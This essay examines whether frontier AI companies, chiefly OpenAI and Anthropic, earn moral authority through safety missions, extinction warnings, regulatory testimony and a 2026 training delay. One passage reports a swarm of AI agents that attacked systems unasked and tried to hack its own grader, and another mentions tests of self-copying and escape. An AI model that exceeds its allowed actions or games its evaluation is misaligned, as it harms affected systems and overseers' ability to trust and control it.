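# Moral authority claimed by AI companies through safety missions, risk warnings and calls for regulation

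## The companies, their claims and what moral authority means

On 29 September 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies met President Donald Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary pact on AI safety. Trump called it "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Some of these companies have presented themselves for years as more than businesses. They have adopted missions to benefit humanity, warned that the technology they build could end human life, and asked governments to regulate them. People disagree about whether this gives the companies moral authority, meaning a right to be heard and followed because others think they act on principle. The answer affects how far governments can leave oversight of AI to the companies that sell it.

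### The companies

Most of the dispute concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five of these companies come up repeatedly.

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the board of the business and held 26% of its shares in October 2025. Sam Altman is chief executive.
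- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it describes itself as "an AI safety and research company". Dario Amodei is chief executive.
- Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory and builds the Gemini models. It sits inside an ordinary listed corporation.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models under Mark Zuckerberg and has mostly kept out of the warnings about extinction.
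- xAI is the company that Elon Musk started in 2023 and that is now part of SpaceX, his rocket company.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made by far the largest claims for themselves, so most of the evidence is about those two.

### What the companies claim

Unlike most large companies, these firms claim a safety mission, warn about the risks of their technology and call for regulation. A company can do any one of these without the others, so they are best considered separately.

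Some AI companies have written a purpose other than profit into their founding documents. OpenAI (2015) announced that it aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". It went further in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, and the directors of an ordinary American company owe theirs to the company and its stockholders. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this duty is hard to escape because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock.

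The Charter also contains an unusual promise for a company. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. The line about fiduciary duty to humanity is more a public promise than a legal obligation, because humanity cannot sue.

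AI companies also warn about the dangers of their own products, although firms normally play down the hazards of what they sell. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, lists them among the signatories and adds that leaders from Meta had not signed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes how, in September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, kept his job but agreed with Coxon that AI could kill humanity, and put the odds of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

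When Anthropic filed to sell stock to the public, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of such filings. The risk factors section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But American securities law requires companies to disclose what might hurt investors, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue over it later. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of conscience than a voluntary one.

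The companies have also asked for regulation. On 16 May 2023 Altman appeared before a subcommittee of the US Senate. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also called for independent audits and for safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape into the wild. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming to Congress to "plead with us to regulate them". He added that many senators had built careers on telling government to get out of the way.

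Durbin was perhaps more impressed than he should have been. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* pointed out that many technology executives had called for regulation of their own industries. Such a call commits a company to very little until someone specifies the rules, and the witnesses wanted different things. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI, and did not think the country needed a new agency. She also openly gave a commercial reason for wanting rules, telling Durbin that trust "is our license to operate".

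### Power, authority and legitimacy

Moral authority is easy to confuse with other things that AI companies plainly do have. Imagine a town after a flood.

Power is the ability to get people to do things regardless of whether they accept one's right to ask. An employer has power when it tells its staff to come back on Monday and they come because they need the wages. Authority is the ability to get others to defer, without force or payment, because they accept that one has the right to be followed. A judge has authority when a homeowner thinks a ruling is wrong but still lets a crew pull down his leaning wall, because he accepts that courts get to settle such matters. Judges can also send bailiffs, but a court that had to send them every time would have power and not much authority. Legitimacy is an audience's belief that an actor or rule is rightful, and the homeowner's attitude to the court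 is an example.

Expert authority rests on recognised knowledge and can exist without any moral standing. When a doctor tells everyone to boil their water, they do it because she knows about infections. They would be wise to do it even if she were rude or practised medicine for the money.

After a flood, a relief charity might ask families whose houses stayed dry to take in strangers. The charity doesn't employ these families, can't legally compel them, and has no special expertise about their homes. They agree because they believe it is trying to help the people who lost their homes. The charity has moral authority, which rests on the belief that its holder acts for a shared good or principle and not for private gain. This authority is fragile in a way that a doctor's is not. If the local paper found that an insurer was paying the charity a fee for every family it placed, the request would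 quickly lose most of its force.

A frontier developer looks much like the employer and the doctor. It has money, customers and staff, and it knows things that outsiders do not. The labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on future models months ahead, so they are often, as Axios put it, "warning about progress invisible to the public and government". It is an open question whether a developer is also like the charity. A senator can believe Amodei about what a model can do and still doubt that he is the right person to decide how soon to build the next one.

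An exchange at the 2023 hearing shows how moral authority differs from expertise. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he said. Moral authority depends on whose interests a person is speaking for, and his answers addressed that rather than his knowledge of AI.

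A company has moral authority if people see it as worth deferring to, so surveys and the conduct of governments can show whether it has that authority, but not whether it deserves it.

### Corporate form, capture and costly signals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken the legal form of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The wording has changed slightly. Willison (2026), a software developer, found in the company's filings that the 2021 version aimed at the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the founders wanted a business because they believed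 Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

A public benefit corporation is less constrained than its name suggests. OpenAI stresses that such a company, unlike a conventional one, has to advance its mission and consider everyone with a stake in it. Anthropic's description is more modest and probably closer to how the form works in practice. It writes that the form gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh harms to outsiders but does not make directors directly accountable to them. A director who sincerely weighs the public interest and then sides with the stockholders has met the legal duty. For this reason, Anthropic added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. A company can also give up the status. Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but it had dropped the status by May 2024,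 according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because a regulator without technical staff needs outside information, draft rules and recruits, and the regulated companies can supply all three. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had just proposed. Altman said that he loved his current job and offered to send the senator recommendations for people who were qualified. The offer wasn't improper, since few people outside the labs understood the technology, but capture can start this way even when everyone behaves well. Quartz took a cynical view of Altman's testimony as a whole, suggesting that a company that expects regulation may as well seem to welcome it and help shape it.

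The last term, "costly signal", comes from economics and biology. It means an act that is evidence of a motive because someone without that motive would lose too much by imitating it. Signing the White House accord sent a signal that required little of the companies, because they were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues noted.

Anthropic's training delay is a better candidate. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. In that passage, Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter under the post pointed to other sacrifices,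 including moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. A company that cared only about winning would not want to copy any of this. This inference assumes that Anthropic could otherwise have started training in November, which outsiders cannot easily check. A firm that was already waiting for chips could announce the same delay without losing any time.

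### A short chronology

- 11 December 2015: OpenAI launches as a nonprofit research company, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- March 2019: OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" company, which lets investors earn returns up to a ceiling.
- 16 May 2023: Altman asks the Senate for an agency to license powerful AI.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement.
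- 28 October 2025: OpenAI announces that its for-profit arm is now a public benefit corporation.
- 26 April 2026: Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, issues new principles for OpenAI that contain neither the fiduciary duty nor the promise to stop competing.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia sign the White House accord.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic's share filing, with its warning about existential risk, becomes public.
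- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces the training delay and calls for legislation.

### Three positions

People who have followed these events mostly hold some version of one of three views.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has earned its moral authority by repeatedly giving up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and by drawing its rivals towards better practices. Critics see the companies' claims as strategic, either as what Axios called "fear-based marketing" or as a bid to write the rules. A third view is that the warnings are sincere but confer no right to lead. This view fits the response of Lifland (2026), who, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, commended Amodei for publishing his thinking and wanted AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

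These views can be combined. Someone might think that OpenAI's requests for regulation are strategic and Anthropic's warnings are sincere, and the record may support different conclusions for different companies and kinds of claim.

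## Can a business hold moral authority?

A business can probably hold some moral authority, though less securely than a church or a charity, and outsiders can easily mistake its other advantages for moral authority. Political scientists were studying moral authority outside the state well before any AI company claimed it. Because there is no world government, international relations researchers have had to explain why states and companies sometimes defer to bodies that cannot force them to. These researchers have mostly placed businesses in categories other than moral authority.

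### A pope against an emperor

Hall, in *Moral Authority as a Power Resource* (1997), compared moral authority with money. A banknote buys bread only because, by convention, people accept it. Hall argued that moral authority likewise becomes useful once a society has a convention of recognising it. His example was medieval Europe, where kings had no secular way to justify their rule and depended on the Church to make it holy.

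His main case is an early thirteenth-century quarrel between Pope Innocent III and Otto IV. Innocent had crowned Otto Holy Roman Emperor, and Otto then seized Italian territory that the Church claimed. Otto had far more force. In November 1210 Innocent placed him under a ban and released his subjects from their oaths of allegiance, and the following March Innocent excommunicated him. German princes revolted and put forward a rival, Frederick of Sicily. In 1212 Innocent ordered everyone in the empire to shun Otto, which made the German clergy choose between pope and emperor. Otto could not find a priest to marry him to Mary of Brabant. By 1214 he had lost the throne.

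Hall probably overstates the case when he concludes that Innocent won mainly by moral authority. Innocent also appealed to Philip Augustus of France, Otto's most dangerous enemy, and a French army beat Otto in battle in 1214. Priests who stayed loyal to Otto risked losing their posts, so some of the priests' obedience to Innocent was a response to power. The princes may have had their own reasons to want Otto gone. Hall himself grants that in an earlier quarrel, between Gregory VII and Henry IV, the pope's condemnation may have given Henry's rivals a pretext for deserting him. A pretext lets people who already want to rebel do so openly and together, but they aren't deferring to the pope.

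The crusades are arguably better evidence. Urban II could not force anyone to go when he called for volunteers in 1095, yet thousands of knights went. Hall relies on the historian Jonathan Riley-Smith, who estimated that equipping himself could cost a knight four or five times his annual income, and who found little evidence that crusaders brought home riches other than relics. Urban did promise them forgiveness of their sins, but that was a reward only to someone who already accepted that a pope could grant it.

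Hall struggled to name a modern international institution with as much moral authority as the medieval papacy. Kings, and later states, had taken much of that authority. An AI company that speaks for humanity is therefore in a much weaker position than Innocent was. There is no convention of deferring to software firms about the common good, so the company has to persuade each audience from scratch.

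### Where scholars place firms and campaigners

Five years later Hall returned to the subject with Thomas Biersteker in *The emergence of private authority in the international system*, which treats authority as power that those subject to it recognise as legitimate. They add that this consent can come from persuasion, trust or apathy. Including apathy is awkward, because a company might then count as an authority only because nobody bothered to object.

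They divide private authority into three types. Market authority belongs to markets, firms and the private bodies that set industry standards. Moral authority belongs to non-governmental organisations and religious movements that work across borders. Mafias and mercenary armies have "illicit" authority. This scheme classes firms under market authority and campaigning organisations under moral authority, more or less by definition. That is a sensible way to organise a book, but it doesn't settle whether a firm might earn the kind of deference that a campaigner gets.

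Deborah Avant, Martha Finnemore and Susan Sell took a more useful approach in *Who Governs the Globe?* (2010). They ask where an organisation's authority comes from. Desentis (2019), in a Spanish summary of their introduction, lists five sources:

- Institutional authority comes from holding office in an established organisation, such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
- Delegated authority is on loan from someone who already has authority.
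- Expert authority comes from specialised knowledge.
- Principled authority comes from embodying principles or values that others accept, and it is what most people mean by moral authority.
- Capacity-based authority comes from being good at getting things done.

These are reasons for deferring, and one organisation can benefit from several of them. The IMF, for example, has institutional authority and adds expert authority by hiring well-known economists. Avant, Finnemore and Sell count both corporations and advocacy groups among those who govern the world. A firm would most naturally hold expert or capacity-based authority, and a campaigning group principled authority, but their scheme allows a firm to hold principled authority too. The three scholars argue that an organisation faces dilemmas when its sources of authority conflict, and even suggest that organisations need hypocrisy to survive.

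In a review of the book, Pinto (2013) called it "quite a leap of faith" to ascribe government-like properties to players other than states. His objection has some force against the word "govern", but less against the narrower observation that people sometimes defer to organisations that aren't states, which is all that matters here.

### The argument that firms are disqualified

Many people would say that a business cannot have moral authority however well it behaves. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

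1. People grant moral authority only to those who seem disinterested.
2. Firms have a legal duty, or at least a strong incentive, to make a profit.
3. Audiences know this and discount whatever principles a firm professes.

If all of this is right, a firm's statements of principle will never win it much deference. Each of the premises is partly true.

#### Does moral authority require disinterest?

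The best support for this premise comes from the sociologists Mehta and Winship. In *Moral Power*, they argue that people can persuade others by their moral stature only if those others see them as well-intentioned, capable of sound moral judgment, and having standing in the community concerned. They say moral philosophers have the intentions and the capability but little standing on most public questions. They also think an argument loses force once people discover self-interest behind it.

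One of their cases is the No Child Left Behind Act, a 2002 American law that made schools answerable for pupils' test results. The teachers' unions had money and members and had long opposed this sort of testing. But legislators, including Democrats, thought the unions cared more about their members than about schools, partly because they had made it hard for districts to fire teachers the districts considered incompetent. The Education Trust, a think tank with fewer than 50 employees, supported the law and helped to shape it. Legislators saw it as impartial and committed to poor children. That reputation may have helped the Education Trust, but it was also on the side that business and both parties favoured, so it is hard to know how much.

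Still, many people with obvious interests have had moral authority. Martin Luther King and everyone he led stood to gain from civil rights laws. Mehta and Winship argue that he had moral authority because many Americans saw his case as resting on universal principles and not solely on the interests of African-Americans. Innocent III also gained from his principles and kept his moral standing. He had obtained territorial concessions from another claimant to the throne before he turned to Otto for the last time, and Frederick later gave him even more.

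So disinterest seems too strict a requirement. An audience needs to believe that self-interest doesn't determine what the speaker says. Speakers can help to establish this by taking a risk or giving something up. The black ministers who worked with the Boston police against gang violence in the 1990s faced regular accusations of self-interest. It helped that they lived in some of the city's most dangerous neighbourhoods and that one of them had given up a career as a doctor.

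Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo, who did much to develop the idea of political corporate responsibility, argue that companies take on political roles where governments cannot or will not regulate, and that they can gain moral legitimacy by justifying their conduct in open discussion with the people it affects. A company must be willing to give reasons and to change course when those reasons fail, but it does not have to be disinterested. The weakness of this argument is that the company often decides who joins the discussion and what happens afterwards.

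#### Are firms so different from campaigners?

*Business authority in global governance* (Mende, 2022) quotes the economist Milton Friedman's view that the only "social responsibility of business is to increase its profits". This view oversimplifies the law, especially for public benefit corporations, but it describes the pressure on managers more accurately. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors has a strong reason to please them, whatever its charter permits.

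Campaigners have incentives as well. In *Advocacy organizations and collective action*, Prakash and Gugerty propose treating advocacy groups as organisations that have both principles and "instrumental incentives", compete with one another and share important features with firms. *Principled instrumentalism*, an article on how such groups behave, uses the example of responses to gross human rights violations. A purely principled group would demand prosecution every time, while a group that weighed costs and benefits would also consider the chance of catching the culprits, the effect on future violations and the effect on its own fundraising.

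Sarah Stroup and Wendy Wong describe a related problem in *The Authority Trap* (2017). Organisations such as Greenpeace, Oxfam and Amnesty International have authority with several audiences, including governments, corporations and other campaigners. To keep all of them listening, these groups avoid radical positions, according to a description of the book on Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of political scientists. Political Science Now's *Theme Panel* says the main finding is that leading groups tend towards "incrementalist strategies". The book suggests that compromise helps these groups keep their authority but leaves them unable to do much with it, though people sometimes take it to show that campaigners lose their authority by compromising.

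The comparison makes firms and campaigners look more alike, but they still differ. A charity can pay its staff well and chase donations, but it has no shareholders to receive the surplus. When Amnesty tones down a report to keep governments listening, it gives up some principle for influence it can use for the same cause, but if a company softens a safety rule to keep its customers, at least part of the gain goes to its owners. Audiences have good reason to treat the two compromises differently, although a company that actually used its influence for its mission would look more like Amnesty.

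#### Do audiences discount what firms say?

Annegret Flohr and colleagues, in *The Role of Business in Global Governance* (2010), described corporations as norm entrepreneurs, a term for people or organisations that try to get others to adopt a new standard of behaviour. Mende cites their work to support the point that companies help frame norms and rules for other companies and even for states. She also thinks that firms active in public matters can gain legitimacy by appealing to human rights or other public interests, but that people then expect them to justify themselves in those terms. In 2018 critics attacked Facebook for failing to remove pages that members of Myanmar's military had set up against the Rohingya minority. The same year it took down an event page for a march against white supremacists in the United States, citing links to Russian disinformation, and local activists accused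 it of censorship.

But a firm can spread a norm without moral authority. Bartley, in *Transnational Corporations and Global Governance*, describes companies that push standards for safety, sustainability and human rights through their supply chains. A factory owner may install fire doors because the factory's biggest customer insists on them, even if the owner thinks the customer is a hypocrite. A firm's motive for setting standards can also be unclear. Haufler, Porter and Cutler (1999), in *Private Authority and International Affairs*, ask whether firms that make rules for their industries are supplying something the public needs or keeping governments from regulating them.

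Microsoft's campaign for a "Digital Geneva Convention" is a good case because it asked governments to act, and Microsoft had much less power over them than a buyer has over a factory. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, proposed a treaty to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack critical infrastructure or technology companies, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. An independent body would investigate attacks. Smith wanted the technology industry to be neutral, like Switzerland. Three months later the WannaCry attack hit computers around the world, including those in British hospitals, through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret.

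That helped Smith's case, but it also made Microsoft's interest obvious. A duty to report flaws would have made its products safer and given it free research from the world's intelligence agencies. The campaign had mixed results. In April 2018 more than 30 companies joined Microsoft in an accord not to help governments attack innocent civilians. That November President Emmanuel Macron of France launched the Paris Call, a non-binding statement of principles for cyberspace backed by Microsoft and more than 50 states. The United States, Russia and China were not among them at the start, though the United States joined in 2021. Governments did not take up the binding treaty Smith had asked for.

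Governments listened to Microsoft, and some of its language entered diplomacy, but the states with the most to give up did not give it up. It is difficult to say how much of this limited success came from moral authority. Microsoft knows a lot about cyberattacks and much of the world runs on its software, so governments would have had to listen to Smith even if they thought he was only protecting the company's interests. France also had its own reasons for wanting to lead on the issue.

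Companies can also borrow credibility from people whom audiences trust more. In Boston, the ministers gave the police what Winship and two colleagues called an "umbrella of legitimacy". Residents believed the ministers knew what the police were doing and would denounce it loudly if it was wrong. The police consulted the ministers before intervening. The arrangement worked because the ministers were free to object. A company that wants the same benefit has to give an outsider the same freedom, and even then most of the moral authority belongs to the outsider.

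### A test for moral deference

Avant told UCI News (2011) that someone who knows why people listen to a governor knows a lot about what that governor must do to stay in power. Asking why people listen can also distinguish moral authority from other kinds of influence. Deference to a company counts as moral only if the company's expertise, market power or control of the technology would not explain it.

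Agreement doesn't count either, since a person who already thought the company was right hasn't deferred to it. The test is strict and will miss some real cases, because people often defer for several reasons at once. That seems better than crediting frontier developers with moral authority whenever someone finds them useful or unavoidable.

A hypothetical company called Larkfield makes AI models for designing proteins. It announces that it will hold back each new model for ninety days while outside biologists look for dangerous uses, and it asks everyone else in the field to do the same. Four organisations agree.

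- A start-up that rents computers from Larkfield waits ninety days to release its own model because otherwise Larkfield will end the contract. That is market power.
- A hospital group uses Larkfield's models and waits because Larkfield doesn't switch on the new version until day ninety. Larkfield controls the technology, and the hospitals have no choice.
- A health ministry writes the ninety days into its guidance because Larkfield has tested more of these models than anyone else. That is expert authority.
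- A university laboratory trains its own models and buys nothing from Larkfield. It has equally good biologists, who think thirty days would be enough. It waits ninety anyway, because Larkfield gave up a large contract by holding back its last model, and the laboratory's director believes that a company willing to do that is trying to protect everyone.

Only the laboratory's deference passes the test. To check this, suppose a newspaper reports that Larkfield's last model wasn't ready and that the customer had already cancelled. The start-up and the hospitals carry on as before because their situation hasn't changed. The ministry probably keeps its guidance, although it may wonder whether Larkfield was honest about its test results too. If the laboratory goes back to waiting thirty days, its deference rested on what it believed about Larkfield's motives. If it keeps waiting ninety, it probably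 had another reason from the start, such as fear of what its funders would say.

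## The companies' case for their own standing

OpenAI and Anthropic don't ask for trust only because they mean well. Their case is mostly about consequences: with a careful company at the front of the field, everyone is safer than they would be without it. The two companies have made this case in pieces over more than a decade, and it fits together roughly like this:

- Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it.
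- How dangerous it is depends on how people build it.
- A careful developer at the frontier can do safety research that others can't, set examples that rivals copy, and tell governments what is coming.
- So a careful developer lowers the total risk by taking part, and its advice deserves weight.

Anthropic calls its decision to build a technology it fears "a calculated bet" in its guidance for the Claude models, as quoted by Hacker News user kouteiheika.

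### Powerful AI is coming anyway

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring.

Anthropic gave a more technical reason in its founding statement of strategy, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked out "scaling laws", which let them predict how much a model would improve with more data and computation. OpenAI's GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Anthropic thought the next five years might bring a further thousandfold increase. It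 put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the one it expected.

Scaling laws predict what more spending will produce, but not whether anyone will spend the money. For that part of the premise, the companies point to their rivals, and increasingly to China. In January 2026 Amodei called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. By November he was describing a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", meaning that he would not want to stop even if everyone could. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

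### The danger depends on the builders

In his second pacing essay, Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend on people's choices, and he objects to those who imagine it as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says a terrorist's ability to make a biological weapon with a model depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

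Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it, and adds that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if it is true. He seems to be right about that, and Anthropic itself was less confident in 2023, when it described three possible worlds. If safety was easy, Anthropic's conduct would matter much less. If catastrophe was plausible but a great deal of work could prevent it, a careful developer could make a large difference. If safety was essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to prove the danger and warn people about it.

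The premise therefore matters most in the middle case, and nobody knows whether that is the actual one. Anthropic also warned that the worst case might look like the best one until AI became very powerful. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but by Anthropic's account the evidence could come very late.

### What a careful developer can do

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic later gave reasons for this view, arguing that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. Researchers also need to see how their methods change as models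 grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need large models to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic considers renting access to another company's model insufficient because some of this research requires retraining the model or studying its internals.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers deep access to frontier models, but a weaker one for running a frontier company. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models and training. With that access, outsiders could do at least some of the research without competing to build frontier models, though a company would still have to grant it.

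Informing the public works in a similar way. Anthropic publishes risk reports hundreds of pages long, and outsiders would know much less without them. But Amodei concedes in the same essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei's evaluators partly address this problem.

### The race to the top

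The most distinctive part of Anthropic's case is its theory of how one company's good behaviour spreads. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", by which he means using competition to make rivals more responsible, not building safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

Amodei gives recruiting as an example. Suppose Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, X, and an engineer turns down other offers because of it. Amodei asks each such recruit to tell the companies they rejected that X was the reason. After a few of these conversations, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested in X". Customers and journalists sometimes create the same pressure. If the rivals then adopt X, Anthropic has to find something new to stand out. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because it works without anyone coordinating it and doesn't require rivals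 to act out of conscience.

Being interested in X is not the same as doing it. The mechanism probably works best for practices that engineers like and that require little sacrifice. A company might publish a safety policy to avoid losing recruits, but it would want a better reason to give up two months of its lead. Mowshowitz also worries that candidates may cite X because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

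Amodei offered a larger example in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic had been the first to issue a responsible scaling policy, its voluntary rules on the safeguards that more capable models require, and that the other companies had followed within a few months. The timing is some evidence that they imitated Anthropic, but the British government was also asking AI companies for published safety policies in late 2023, before its summit at Bletchley Park, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

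He also described the years since he left OpenAI as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. If his theory of a race to the top is correct, this is a poor experiment, because Anthropic changes how OpenAI behaves and OpenAI therefore can't show what would have happened without Anthropic.

Amodei admits that although the leading company does the most to improve its rivals' practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the race to the top still works from second place, but less powerfully. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. He considers this a bad trade because he regards Anthropic's "top" as badly inadequate. The case for Anthropic depends on which effect is larger. Nobody has measured either, though Amodei says the company's record "validates the overall strategy".

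### Giving way to a safer rival

In its Charter, OpenAI gave an unusually direct answer to the suspicion that "someone careful must lead" will always turn out to mean "we must lead". It wrote that it would try to build AGI itself but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It also promised to stop competing with a safer project that came close to AGI first. The reason it gave was a fear that the last stage of development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

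The rest of the Charter also presents OpenAI as holding its power for other people. OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It declared its duty to humanity, acknowledged that it would need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It also expected to publish less of its research as the technology became more dangerous.

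A company that kept the promise to stand aside would give strong evidence of its motives. But the wording left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to building AGI, and to work out the terms case by case. In the principles that replaced this language in 2026, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That allows for a joint delay, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to standing aside for a rival.

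### Why 2023 was too early and 2026 was not

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because developers would not have known what to do with the time. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He says today's models offer almost endless insight into what goes wrong, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

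Two developments changed Amodei's mind about speed. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He believes this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He adds that milder incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

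His plan has three steps: the embedded evaluators, common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators immediately. In the second essay he proposed legislation and announced further steps, including the training delay. All of these measures would pace development rather than halt it. He uses "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it.

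A year of safety research is plausibly worth more now than it was in 2023, but the claim that a pause would have made little sense then is harder to defend. Two weeks before the open letter, Anthropic had listed six lines of safety research it was already pursuing, and more time would presumably have helped with them. Amodei also values slowing down because it gives the public time to deliberate, and legislators could have used that time in 2023 regardless of how capable the models were.

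### Which rivals agreed

Amodei published the first essay on the morning of Saturday 12 September 2026. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the replies in order. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at half past twelve. Hassabis said that evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

Altman's reply went furthest. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding, "we will do the same." *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. He said these limits could loosen as safety measures and human abilities improve.

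OpenAI's promise on evaluators looks like an example of the race to the top, since Anthropic moved first and its closest rival matched it within hours. The broader agreement is weaker evidence that anyone deferred to Amodei. Altman said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Members of Congress were also demanding action that week, which gave every company a reason to look cooperative.

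### Good motives and a say in the rules

Even if every premise is true, the argument only gives a reason to think a careful developer means well and to listen to what it knows. It does not show that the developer should help decide the rules, a stronger claim that people sometimes take from it. A hospital would not let a surgeon write the rules for investigating her own operations, however skilled and devoted to her patients she was.

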